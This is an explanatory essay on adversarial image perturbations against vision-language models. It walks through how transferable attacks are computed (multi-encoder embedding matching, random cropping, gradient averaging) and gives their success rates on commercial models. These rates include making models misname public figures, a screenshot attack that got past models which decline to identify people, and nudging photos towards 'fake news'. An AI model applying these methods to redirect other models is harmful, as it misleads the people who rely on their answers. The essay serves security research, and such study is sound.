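# What adversarial images show about the concepts of vision-language models

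## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what an adversarial perturbation is

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Asked to describe an ordinary photograph, it usually writes roughly what a person would. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimization, that changes a model's output. In an image, the perturbation changes the pixel values so slightly that people still see the original scene, perhaps with a little grain, but the model may describe something that is not there.

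Researchers found such perturbations in image classifiers in 2013, and vision-language models are vulnerable to them too. This is a security problem, because anyone who can give a model an image may be able to choose its output. The perturbations also raise a question about concepts. Suppose a model and a person both label a picture an elephant, and a change that the person barely notices makes the model answer "clock". The model may never have had the concept of an elephant, only a stand-in that happens to give the same answers. Or it may rely on much the same features as the person, but compute them in a way that small changes can disrupt. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the model gets from pixels to an answer.

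### From pixels to a text answer

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue, usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A language model works on a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, which turns pixels into vectors, and a small network that converts those vectors into ones the language model can use.

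*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, reads an image. The model cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. An encoder with about 417 million parameters produces a vector for each patch. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 vectors, and a linear projection (multiplication by one learned matrix) brings them to the width that the language model needs. They then go into the prompt. The Qwen 2.5 VL models work in a similar way. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), their patch vectors take their places in the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, using both the image vectors and the word vectors.

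The encoder is normally a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches of side P. A patch of 14 × 14 pixels in three colours is a list of 588 numbers. A learned matrix maps this list to a vector, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. Each layer then mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of an elephant's grey skin comes to depend on the trunk beside it. The paper's design also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence, and its final state represents the whole image. Many attacks target this whole-image embedding.

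The parts often come from separate training runs. The Qwen Team built Qwen3-VL from an existing encoder and an existing language model, joined by a small merger network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). They first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of data that included images with captions, and then trained all three parts together.

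A growing number of models depart from this design. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most models still use a pretrained encoder, but that Kimi K3 trains its own from scratch along with the language model, and that some models, such as Gemma 4 12B, have no encoder and take in patches directly. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) tested what a pretrained encoder adds by shuffling the patches within each image. In their small models, the encoder lowered the prediction error on the accompanying text when the patches were in order, but made almost no difference for five of six image types when they were shuffled. This suggests that the encoder helped by using the arrangement of the patches, above all to read printed text.

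### Training on captions

Many of the pretrained encoders learned from captions by a method called CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. The training compares the two embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

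Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes all N × N similarities. It then adjusts both networks to raise the N similarities between true partners and lower the other N² − N. If s_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

−log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ),

where τ is a learned number that sets how heavily near misses count. The same loss runs in the other direction, from each caption to all the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every step involved more than a billion pairings, nearly all of them wrong.

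The result is one space in which pictures of dogs lie near the word "dog". To classify a new picture, one embeds it along with the names of the candidate classes and picks the name closest to the picture. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. Gemma 3's encoder, SigLIP, belongs to the same family.

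This training rewards the model for using any pattern in the pixels that helps it pick the right caption out of the batch, whether or not a person would use that pattern or could even see it.

Outsiders partly have to guess how closely the closed commercial models follow this design. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Google and OpenAI among six companies that earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size, components and architecture. According to their user documentation, OpenAI counts image input to GPT-6 Astra in patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so a 1024 × 1024 image makes 1,024 patches, and Anthropic counts one visual token for each 28 × 28 patch. Neither count shows whether a separate encoder then processes the patches, or what that encoder was trained on.

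### The perturbation problem

Write an image as a list x of n numbers, scaled so that each lies between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a second list δ of the same length and gives the model x + δ. The rule is that no entry of δ may exceed a fixed budget ε in either direction:

|δ_i| ≤ ε for every i,

and that every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. By custom one writes the budget as a fraction of 255, after the steps in which computers store pixel values. With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The limit holds for each colour of each pixel separately, and an attacker is free to change all of them at once. It does not guarantee that nobody can detect the change. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put it more carefully: with a suitable ε, the predominant signal of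 the original class stays mostly intact.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for a δ that causes any error, while in a targeted attack, the attacker looks for one that causes a particular wrong answer. For a classifier with a fixed list of labels, the first means lowering the probability of the correct label, and the second means raising the probability of a chosen wrong one. A vision-language model can write anything, so attackers often define the goal with a second image instead of a label. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the δ that brings the embedding of a perturbed source image as close as possible to the embedding of a target image. If the attack works, the model describes the target while people still see the source.

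Trial and error would not work because there are too many permitted images. At ε = 8/255, each stored value has up to 17 permitted settings, so for an image of 224 × 224 pixels the number of permitted images has about 185,000 digits. The gradient makes the search feasible. It is a list of numbers that shows, for every pixel value, how fast the goal improves as that value rises. The attacker computes the gradient, moves every value slightly in the direction that improves the goal, brings any value that has left the budget back within it, and repeats.

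Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open model, and an attack that uses them is called white-box. An attack on a closed model is black-box, because the attacker sees only the model's answers. The attacker can still compute the perturbation on an open model, called the surrogate, and then try it on the closed one. A perturbation transfers if it works on a model it was not computed on, and this is common enough that Jia and colleagues could make commercial models describe their target images.

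### The discovery, and why tiny changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the phenomenon in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the problem slightly differently, looking for the smallest change to an image that makes the network output a chosen wrong label. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and made changes that were hard to see but caused it to label every one an ostrich.

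Random noise was much less effective than adversarial perturbations. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time under noise that made the images hardly readable, while perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. It was more puzzling that perturbations computed on one network also fooled others. Those computed on a small network with two layers of 200 units caused another, with layers of 100 units, to misclassify 20.3% of the images, while stronger random noise caused it no errors. Some perturbations also fooled networks trained on separate sets of images.

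A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Take a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the products. A perturbation δ changes its output by Σ w_i δ_i. To make this as large as possible within the budget, one sets δ_i to +ε wherever the weight is positive and to −ε wherever it is negative. Every term then equals ε|w_i|, and the total shift is

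ε Σ |w_i|.

An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one value within the budget can then move the output by only 0.0003, and even taking it from 0 to 1 moves the output by only 0.01. Changing all the values within the budget can move it by 47.

Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its terms mostly cancel. If each δ_i is +ε or −ε with equal probability, the average shift is zero and the typical shift is about 0.12, roughly 390 times smaller than the shift of 47 produced by the chosen signs. The gap widens with resolution. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples the number of values. If the weights stay the same size, which training does not guarantee, the worst-case shift also quadruples, while the typical shift from noise only doubles.

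Goodfellow and colleagues then treated a deep network as if it were roughly linear near any given image, with the gradient in the role of the weights. This gave them a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇_x J),

where J is the loss that the network's training had tried to lower. On a truly linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The budget there was a generous 0.25, though the digits are practically black and white and people read them without trouble. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the digits perturbed in the same way.

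*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether deep networks really are that linear, using networks made of many linear pieces joined together. An image and its perturbed version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This is strong evidence against the claim that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The sum is still exact for a linear unit, and it still explains why an input with 150,528 adjustable values gives an attacker so much room to change the output. But it doesn't explain why trained networks are vulnerable, since the human eye also takes in a great many values and people still recognize the elephant.

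### Three senses of "shared concept"

Goodfellow and colleagues took the results to suggest that classifiers, even very accurate ones, are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They likened what classifiers learn to a Potemkin village, a façade that is convincing on natural images but exposed by unnatural ones.

That may be right, but it doesn't distinguish between several possible meanings of the claim that a model and a person share a concept.

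- *On ordinary inputs*: they give the same verdicts on the kinds of image that cameras and people normally produce.
- *Through the same features*: they also reach those verdicts by way of the same properties of the image, such as the trunk and the ears.
- *On all inputs*: they give the same verdicts on every image that could exist, including images that somebody has built to separate them.

Imagine two shoppers who pick ripe bananas, one by colour and the other by smell. In an ordinary shop they nearly always agree, but if someone paints a green banana yellow, only the first will think it is ripe. They share the concept of a ripe banana on ordinary inputs, but they use different features to recognise one. Now imagine that both judge by colour, but one wears flawed glasses that make a green peel look yellow when it has a faint pattern of dots. They will disagree about a green banana with those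 dots, even though both judge by colour.

A successful adversarial perturbation could be like either the dotted banana or the painted one, and the disagreement between model and person does not by itself show which. It does show that they do not share the concept across every input, but that is a demanding standard, and two people would probably fail it too, given enough odd pictures. The model and the person still agree on ordinary inputs. That agreement is also the first place to look for support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learning systems converge on the same useful high-level concepts. The open question is about features, and answering it requires examining what the perturbations contain and whether they affect people.

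## How well perturbations made on open encoders redirect frontier models

To mislead a closed model, attackers usually alter an image so that it fools several open encoders at once, and hope that the closed model makes the same mistake. This often works on the closed models that researchers tried in 2026, but the success rate depends heavily on the model, the size of the change to the image and what the researchers count as success.

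### Matching embeddings in several encoders at once

Call the source image x, the target image t and the open encoders f_1, …, f_M. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

Σ_m cos( f_m(x + δ), f_m(t) ), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i.

Each term in the formula is the cosine similarity between the perturbed source and the target according to one encoder. The formula doesn't involve the closed model, and it contains no label or wrong sentence for that model to write. The attacker finishes the image before uploading it to the closed model and asking for a description.

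The sum over encoders matters because a search that uses only one may settle on a δ that exploits some peculiarity other models will not share. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of attack on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. An older attack that uses a single CLIP encoder succeeded on at most 3% of images. M-Attack, which uses several encoders, succeeded on 40% of images for the two OpenAI models and 85% for Claude. M-Attack also matches random crops of the images, so the number of encoders does not account for the whole gap.

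Jia and colleagues use five open models: three versions of CLIP; DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions; and InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model. Their search starts from the unchanged source image and takes 300 steps. At each step, the program makes five copies of the image, with brightness ranging from a quarter to four times the original and random shifts in colour balance. It then takes one gradient step to bring these copies closer to the target in all five models. Each step is 1/255 per pixel value, within a budget of 16/255. The copies vary because the attacker does not know how the closed model's software adjusts an image before the model receives it. The objective matches both the embedding of the whole image and groups of patch embeddings, so that parts of the source come to resemble parts of the target.

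These attacks need only ordinary equipment. Zhao and colleagues ran a light version of theirs on one consumer graphics card in about 24 seconds per image.

### Success on the models of 2026

For their main tests, Jia and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from a dataset made for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They drew 1,000 target photographs at random from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They asked the closed model to describe the perturbed image in no more than 25 words, and then to describe the target. GPT-4o read the two descriptions and rated their similarity in meaning from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 or more counted as success.

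In August 2026 they ran this test on five recent commercial models. They also ran two earlier attacks, MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 (the method of Zhao and colleagues), on the same image pairs, with the same open models and budget.

| Closed model | Jia and colleagues' attack | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% | 29.6% |
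| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 31.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% | 55.3% |

Chance agreement between descriptions cannot explain rates like these. Jia and colleagues also tried a weak older attack, Chain of Attack, on six slightly earlier commercial models, and it succeeded in about 0.1% of cases. So if a perturbation does nothing, the descriptions of two unrelated photographs almost never reach a rating of 0.5. The successes also did not come mainly from pairs that were already alike. On the same six models, the average CLIP similarity between the unperturbed source and target was 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones.

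A low success rate is weak evidence that a model is robust, because the measured rate is only a lower bound on how often a perturbation within the budget could redirect the model. The two earlier attacks succeeded on GPT-5.6 Luna about 25% of the time, and a better search with the same encoders and budget more than doubled that rate. The gap was wider on the six earlier models, where Chain of Attack succeeded 0.1% of the time and the new method 75.0%.

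Newer models were not consistently harder to redirect. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded less often on the three GPT-5.6 models than on GPT-5.5 (69.6%), and less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Claude Opus 4.8 (82.2%). But it succeeded slightly more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%).

Zhao and colleagues tested a later generation of models on 100 image pairs, with the same perturbation budget of 16/255 and a looser rule for success. M-Attack-V2 redirected GPT-6 Astra in 60% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 61%, GPT-6 Luna in 76%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97% and Grok 4.7 in 98%. When they added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to their CLIP encoders, the rates for the three GPT-6 models rose to between 73% and 83%. Neither they nor Jia and colleagues tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

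Researchers have run M-Attack, the predecessor of this method, on several generations of models, so its results give a rough view of change over time. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack and reported that it redirected GPT-4o in 95% of cases but Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only 29%. In the later tests by Zhao and colleagues, it redirected GPT-5 in 98% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning made little difference. It redirected GPT-6 Astra in 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 85%, so Anthropic's model was now easier to redirect than OpenAI's. The judge that rated the descriptions had also changed, but that can hardly account for swings of more than 50 points in opposite directions. The companies' publications about their models do not explain the reversal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is much more capable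 than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but was redirected far more often, which counts against the idea that a model becomes harder to redirect simply by becoming more capable.

The perturbations also survive ordinary image handling fairly well. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues, with 100 pairs and six commercial models, saving the images as JPEG files at quality 75 lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. Replacing each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. Zhao and colleagues tried a stronger treatment, in which an image generator adds noise to the picture and then reconstructs it. At the heavier of two settings, M-Attack-V2 succeeded only 6% to 8% of the time on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, but at that setting the treatment nearly generates the image from scratch.

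### Misidentified people

These attacks were refined over years. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich, tests how much refinement the effect needs by deliberately using no new technique. They maximised the sum of cosine similarities over several public CLIP models, using the standard method of small steps. Their budget was 8/255, half that of the tests above, but they ran the search for far longer, 15,000 steps.

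Their largest test of misidentification used photographs of ten public figures, including Beyoncé, Jackie Chan and Taylor Swift. They perturbed each photograph towards each of the other nine people, making 90 images, and asked four models who was in the picture. They left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both decline to identify people from photographs.

| Model | Did not name the person shown | Named the chosen person |
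|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

Requiring a model to name a particular person is a harder test than requiring its description to share a subject with a target photograph. "A woman singing on a stage" might match another picture of a woman on a stage well enough, but it would fail the naming test.

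The models gave the chosen name more often when the two people resembled each other in certain ways. Averaged over the models, perturbing a photograph of a man towards another man worked in 52% of cases, and towards a woman in 23%. This is only weak evidence, because the set had just six men and four women and the photographs also differed in pose and lighting. By contrast, resemblance between source and target made almost no difference for the scenes in the tests by Jia and colleagues.

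Another attack worked on the two models that had declined. Zhang and colleagues took a screenshot of a newspaper report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, perturbed the whole image towards a photograph of Elon Musk, and asked who the person in the article was. Five of six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered Musk every time, although the text named Ahn. Only Llama 4 Maverick gave the right name. However, the attack failed on every model when the researchers perturbed only the photograph. It also failed when they perturbed the whole screenshot but asked what the article said about the person, a question that directs the model to the text.

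They also showed Claude Opus 4.6 a computer-generated picture of a woman next to a copy perturbed towards a picture of a man. The model described two people of different genders, and Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT gave similar answers. When the researchers asked which picture had been manipulated, all three models chose correctly and pointed to visible noise. So the models had picked up signs of tampering but had not used them to correct their descriptions.

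One result from the same paper is harder to interpret. CLIP places texts in the same space as images, so a phrase can also serve as the target, and Zhang and colleagues perturbed eight well-known historical photographs towards "fake news". When asked whether the pictures were authentic, GPT-5.4 called the events fake in 67.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. The perturbation may have conveyed the idea of fakery. But it was also a form of tampering, and a model that detected the noise might have called the events fake for that reason alone. The test with the ten public figures does not have this problem, because noise alone gives a model no reason to answer "Beyoncé".

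### How small the changes are

Whether people notice a perturbation depends on the picture, its resolution and how closely they look, as well as on the budget. The budget alone therefore doesn't make a perturbation imperceptible, though papers on these attacks often use that word. Nearly all the highest success rates come from a budget of 16/255. Li and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, also tried smaller budgets.

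| Closed model | Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | M-Attack | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | M-Attack | 1% | 5% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | M-Attack-V2 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

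In 2025, an attack that almost always worked on GPT-4o at 16/255 worked about a quarter of the time at 4/255, the budget that best fits the word "imperceptible". On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it hardly worked at 4/255 or 8/255. The later attack does better at small budgets, and 8/255 is enough on Grok 4.7, but it still succeeds in at most 20% of cases on the GPT-6 models at 4/255. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with their ten public figures: models almost never named the chosen person at 4/255, but did so between 56% and 78% of the time at 16/255.

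Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are "not fully imperceptible". Even at 4/255 or 8/255, perturbations computed on CLIP models tend to leave some visible features, especially in high-resolution pictures. They describe the change to the newspaper screenshot as fairly apparent. Pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed a budget of 32/255. In a small study by Zhao and colleagues, people who knew that some images were perturbed picked out 42% of the perturbed ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255.

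Adversarial images are most puzzling as evidence about a model's concepts when people cannot detect the change that makes the model describe a different scene. At 4/255 such changes sometimes succeed, but they usually fail on most of the models tested. The high success rates come from changes that are often visible to attentive people, who still recognise the original scene.

### Why rates from different papers do not compare

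MPCAttack succeeded on 98% of images with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, and on 68.3% with Claude Opus 5 in those by Jia and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 may be more robust, but the two papers also used different thresholds, judges and image pairs, and the effects of these differences can't be separated using the published rates.

The threshold for success probably matters a lot. Jia and colleagues count a similarity rating of 0.5 or more as success, while Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use 0.3. In the instructions Jia and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a rating between 0.3 and 0.5 means the descriptions share a general theme but are not very similar, and a rating between 0.5 and 0.7 means they share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. Suppose the target shows a child eating cake and the model describes a family at a party. A judge might rate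 this pair at 0.4, which would count as a success with the 0.3 threshold but not with the 0.5 threshold.

The judge is a language model. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, as did Jia and colleagues, while Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol, which they also attacked. The judge reads only the descriptions, so the perturbation cannot mislead it, but two judges may use the same scale differently.

To make the scoring less dependent on a judge's impression, Li and colleagues also labelled each target by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many of them the model's description matched. (GPT-4o did the matching, and they checked a fifth of its decisions.) On GPT-4o, 95% of attacks succeeded by the similarity rating, but only 82% of the descriptions matched at least one keyword, 54% at least half, and 13% all of them. Even an accurate description of the target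 would probably miss some keywords, so the 13% probably understates the attack's success. But the 95% evidently includes many descriptions that contained only part of the target scene. A description can also match one keyword by chance. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, about 15% of descriptions still matched at least one after the nearly useless single-encoder attack.

Small samples add uncertainty. With 100 image pairs, a true rate of 60% will often produce a measured rate anywhere between 50% and 70%. M-Attack-V2 scored 60% on GPT-6 Astra in the main comparison by Zhao and colleagues, 68% in their test of different budgets, and 53% with 1,000 pairs. The set of 100 may also be easier. Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on six commercial models with both 100 and 1,000 pairs, and all three scored about ten points higher on the smaller set.

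Papers also differ in what they let the attacker do and in which result they report first. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 97% on a group of models that includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To reach 97%, the attacker first queries the closed model with parts of the image covered to learn which regions its description depends on. Without these queries, the best result is 93%. Both figures are maxima, whereas Jia and colleagues' range of 55.7% to 81.2% covers every model in their August tests, including the hardest to fool. A real attacker might do better than any of these averages because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they could try several source and target images in private and publish only one that works.

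The largest difference is between how often the attack changes a model's answer and how often it produces the answer the attacker chose. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to name the person shown in 84.4% of the perturbed photographs, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22.2%. The second figure is more informative about the model's concepts. A model that no longer recognises Jackie Chan may just have lost the details it needed. But if it answers "Taylor Swift" because the attacker pushed the picture towards her embedding in a few public encoders, the perturbation must have carried something about her that a separately built model could also use.

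## What the perturbations that transfer contain

The pattern that makes a closed model answer "Taylor Swift" to a photograph of someone else could be a faint picture that people would also recognise if it were stronger, which would suggest that models and people share at least some features. It could also be something that many encoders respond to but people cannot read, which would suggest that models rely on different features from people.

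Perturbations that transfer have more structure than those that fail. In an older experiment on image classifiers, people could often interpret this structure. It is much less clear whether people could interpret the perturbations that redirect current models.

### Why some perturbations fail

Before building M-Attack, Li and colleagues examined perturbations from three earlier attacks that had mostly failed on commercial models. The changes covered the image almost evenly, and their values were close to uniformly distributed. The models often gave vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Among failed attempts, the share of vague answers ranged from 6% for one attack on GPT-4o to 76% for another on Gemini 2.0. Li and colleagues concluded that the models detected something unusual but could not interpret it.

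One of the earlier attacks, SSA-CWA, changed pixel values about twice as much on average as M-Attack did within the same budget, but it succeeded on only 9% of images with GPT-4o, compared with 95% for M-Attack. Small perturbations therefore do not explain why the earlier attacks failed.

The uniform distribution is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows how often each size of change occurs but not where. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph, for example, destroys the picture without changing the distribution of pixel values. Li and colleagues also saw rough shapes in the perturbations of SSA-CWA and of AnyAttack, another of the three, but thought the shapes lacked fine detail.

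M-Attack adds detail by cropping. At each step it cuts out a random window covering between half and all of the perturbed image, enlarges it to full size, and moves its embedding towards the target's. Because the window keeps moving, many parts of the image have to resemble the target on their own, whereas a search that always uses the whole image can succeed with any pattern that works for the whole image at once. The windows overlap most in the middle, so the changes build up there.

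Li and colleagues compared cropping both images, only the source, only the target, and neither. Cropping the source improved transfer, and cropping the target as well added little. The version with no cropping brought the whole perturbed image closest to the target in the open encoders' embedding space, but it transferred worst.

This suggests that the similarity score can be raised in many ways, some of which work only on the encoders used in the search. Jia and colleagues saw a milder sign of this when they varied the number of search steps. Mean success on six commercial models rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, then fell to 82.5% after 400 and was 84.5% after 500.

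Local detail alone is also not enough. When Li and colleagues used only small windows, covering 10% to 40% of the image, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 26% to zero on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Success on the two models also depended on different encoders. Leaving out the encoder with the smallest patches reduced success on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%, while leaving out the one with the largest patches hardly affected GPT-4o but reduced success on Claude from 26% to 3%. GPT-4o may respond more to fine detail and Claude more to overall layout, although the encoders also differed in size and training data.

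### What averaging brings out

The gradient used to build a perturbation contains a good deal of noise, some of which comes from the way vision transformers divide an image into patches. Zhao and colleagues compared the gradients from pairs of overlapping windows in the same image. Even on the pixels that two windows shared, the gradients in vision transformers had a cosine similarity below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the total area the windows covered. A vision transformer cuts its input along a fixed grid, so a slight shift puts different pixels into each patch and changes the gradient everywhere. ResNet-50, which has no such grid, gave much more consistent gradients.

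Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the gradient from a window T as a sum of two parts,

g_T = μ + ξ_T,

where μ is the part that all windows share and ξ_T is peculiar to one window. Averaging over K windows keeps μ and shrinks the rest. If σ² is the variance of a single gradient and ρ the average correlation between the peculiar parts, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ².

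Averaging gradients over ten windows cuts the variance to a tenth if the gradients are uncorrelated, and to about a fifth if their correlation is 0.1. M-Attack-V2 uses this averaging, and its successive gradients have a similarity of about 0.2, compared with near zero for M-Attack. M-Attack-V2 also transfers better, but it changes the choice of encoders and the handling of the target too, so averaging may not account for the whole gain.

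Another way to clean the gradient is to weaken its finest patterns. A gradient over an image is a sum of smooth patterns (low frequencies) and rapidly alternating ones (high frequencies). In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) multiplied each component of the gradient by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the smoothest pattern to 1 for the finest. This raised the attack's success rate from 39.0% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 72.7% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 53.1% to 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the fine patterns seem to help on Gemini, so they are not all accidents of the open encoders.

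Averaging can also make a perturbation readable to people. Menn, Feng and colleagues showed this with image classifiers in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), before the current attacks on vision-language models existed. They took 200 photographs from 20 classes, such as sharks, teapots and ambulances. They made ten copies of each photograph, added slight random noise to each copy, and computed an untargeted perturbation of every copy on each of 270 networks. They then averaged each photograph's 2,700 perturbations into one.

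A perturbation from a single network looked like noise, but the average across networks often showed the object's outline. Participants saw the averaged perturbation without the photograph and picked a class from the list of 20. For one of the attack methods, they were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which was not used to make the perturbations, correctly classified 56.0% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those from a single network. Menn and colleagues did not show people the single-network perturbations, so only the VGG-16 results compare the two kinds directly.

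The averaged perturbations were also far more damaging. At a budget of about 5/255, they reduced the mean accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network reduced it to 63.3%. Most of the damage therefore came from the part that the networks had in common. Much of that part lay on the object. Keeping only the changes inside the object's outline reduced accuracy to between 32% and 37%, compared with between 61% and 69% for changes in the background, although the background was larger.

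Some participants answered "shark" when shown a perturbation of a shark photograph, made to stop networks from recognising the shark. This is good evidence that the networks relied on parts of the picture that people also use, but it doesn't show that a perturbation adds a new object. The perturbation contained something like a photographic negative of the shark, which weakened the contrast of the original. An outline could also appear simply because the networks were most sensitive where the object was.

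Targeted perturbations, which are closer to the attacks on current models, gave subtler results. When Menn and colleagues changed a hen towards a rooster, the averaged perturbation made the comb larger and redder. A Siamese cat changed towards a tiger gained orange fur and clearer stripes. A person painting over the image might make the same changes, but these pairs were closely related. For unrelated pairs, such as a car and a snake, different networks produced different features, which tended to cancel in the average. The attacks on current models work much better on unrelated pairs, perhaps because a target image specifies one particular scene, while the label "snake" covers many different snakes.

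### What survives changes to the image

A picture of a dog still shows a dog when it is darkened or tinted yellow, but a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values may stop working after such changes. To account for this, Jia and colleagues vary brightness and colour balance during their search. They also match groups of patches.

In tests with 100 image pairs on six commercial models, leaving out the variation in brightness and colour reduced the mean success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%, and leaving out the patch matching reduced it to 69.2%. Without the brightness and colour variation, success fell from 81% to 50% on GPT-5.4, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

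This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that random colour changes were of little use. However, Li and colleagues tried colour changes as a substitute for cropping, whereas Jia and colleagues removed them from an attack that kept its patch matching. Colour variation may be unable to create local detail but still help a search that already does.

Jia and colleagues then passed the finished images through six filters that might remove a perturbation. Mean success across the filters was 68.8%. Besides the JPEG compression and median filtering described earlier, they reduced the colour depth to 4 bits, which left success at 77.8%. This gives each colour channel only 16 levels, about 17 steps apart on the usual 0–255 scale, which is slightly more than the whole perturbation budget of 16. The attack therefore cannot depend on precise pixel values. A filter that reduces variation between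 neighbouring pixels left success at 73.7%, and two neural networks designed to clean images left it at 61.8% and 58.7%.

The perturbations in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack seem to combine coarse structure with finer patterns that smoothing destroys. In a test on GPT-5 with 50 images, the attack succeeded 94% of the time without a filter. Strong JPEG compression hardly changed this, but replacing each pixel with an average of its surroundings reduced success to 56%, and median filtering reduced it to 64%.

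None of these filters can show whether the coarse structure is a recognizable picture, because broad blotches that meant nothing to a person would survive compression just as well as a faint image of an elephant.

### Answers that are only partly redirected

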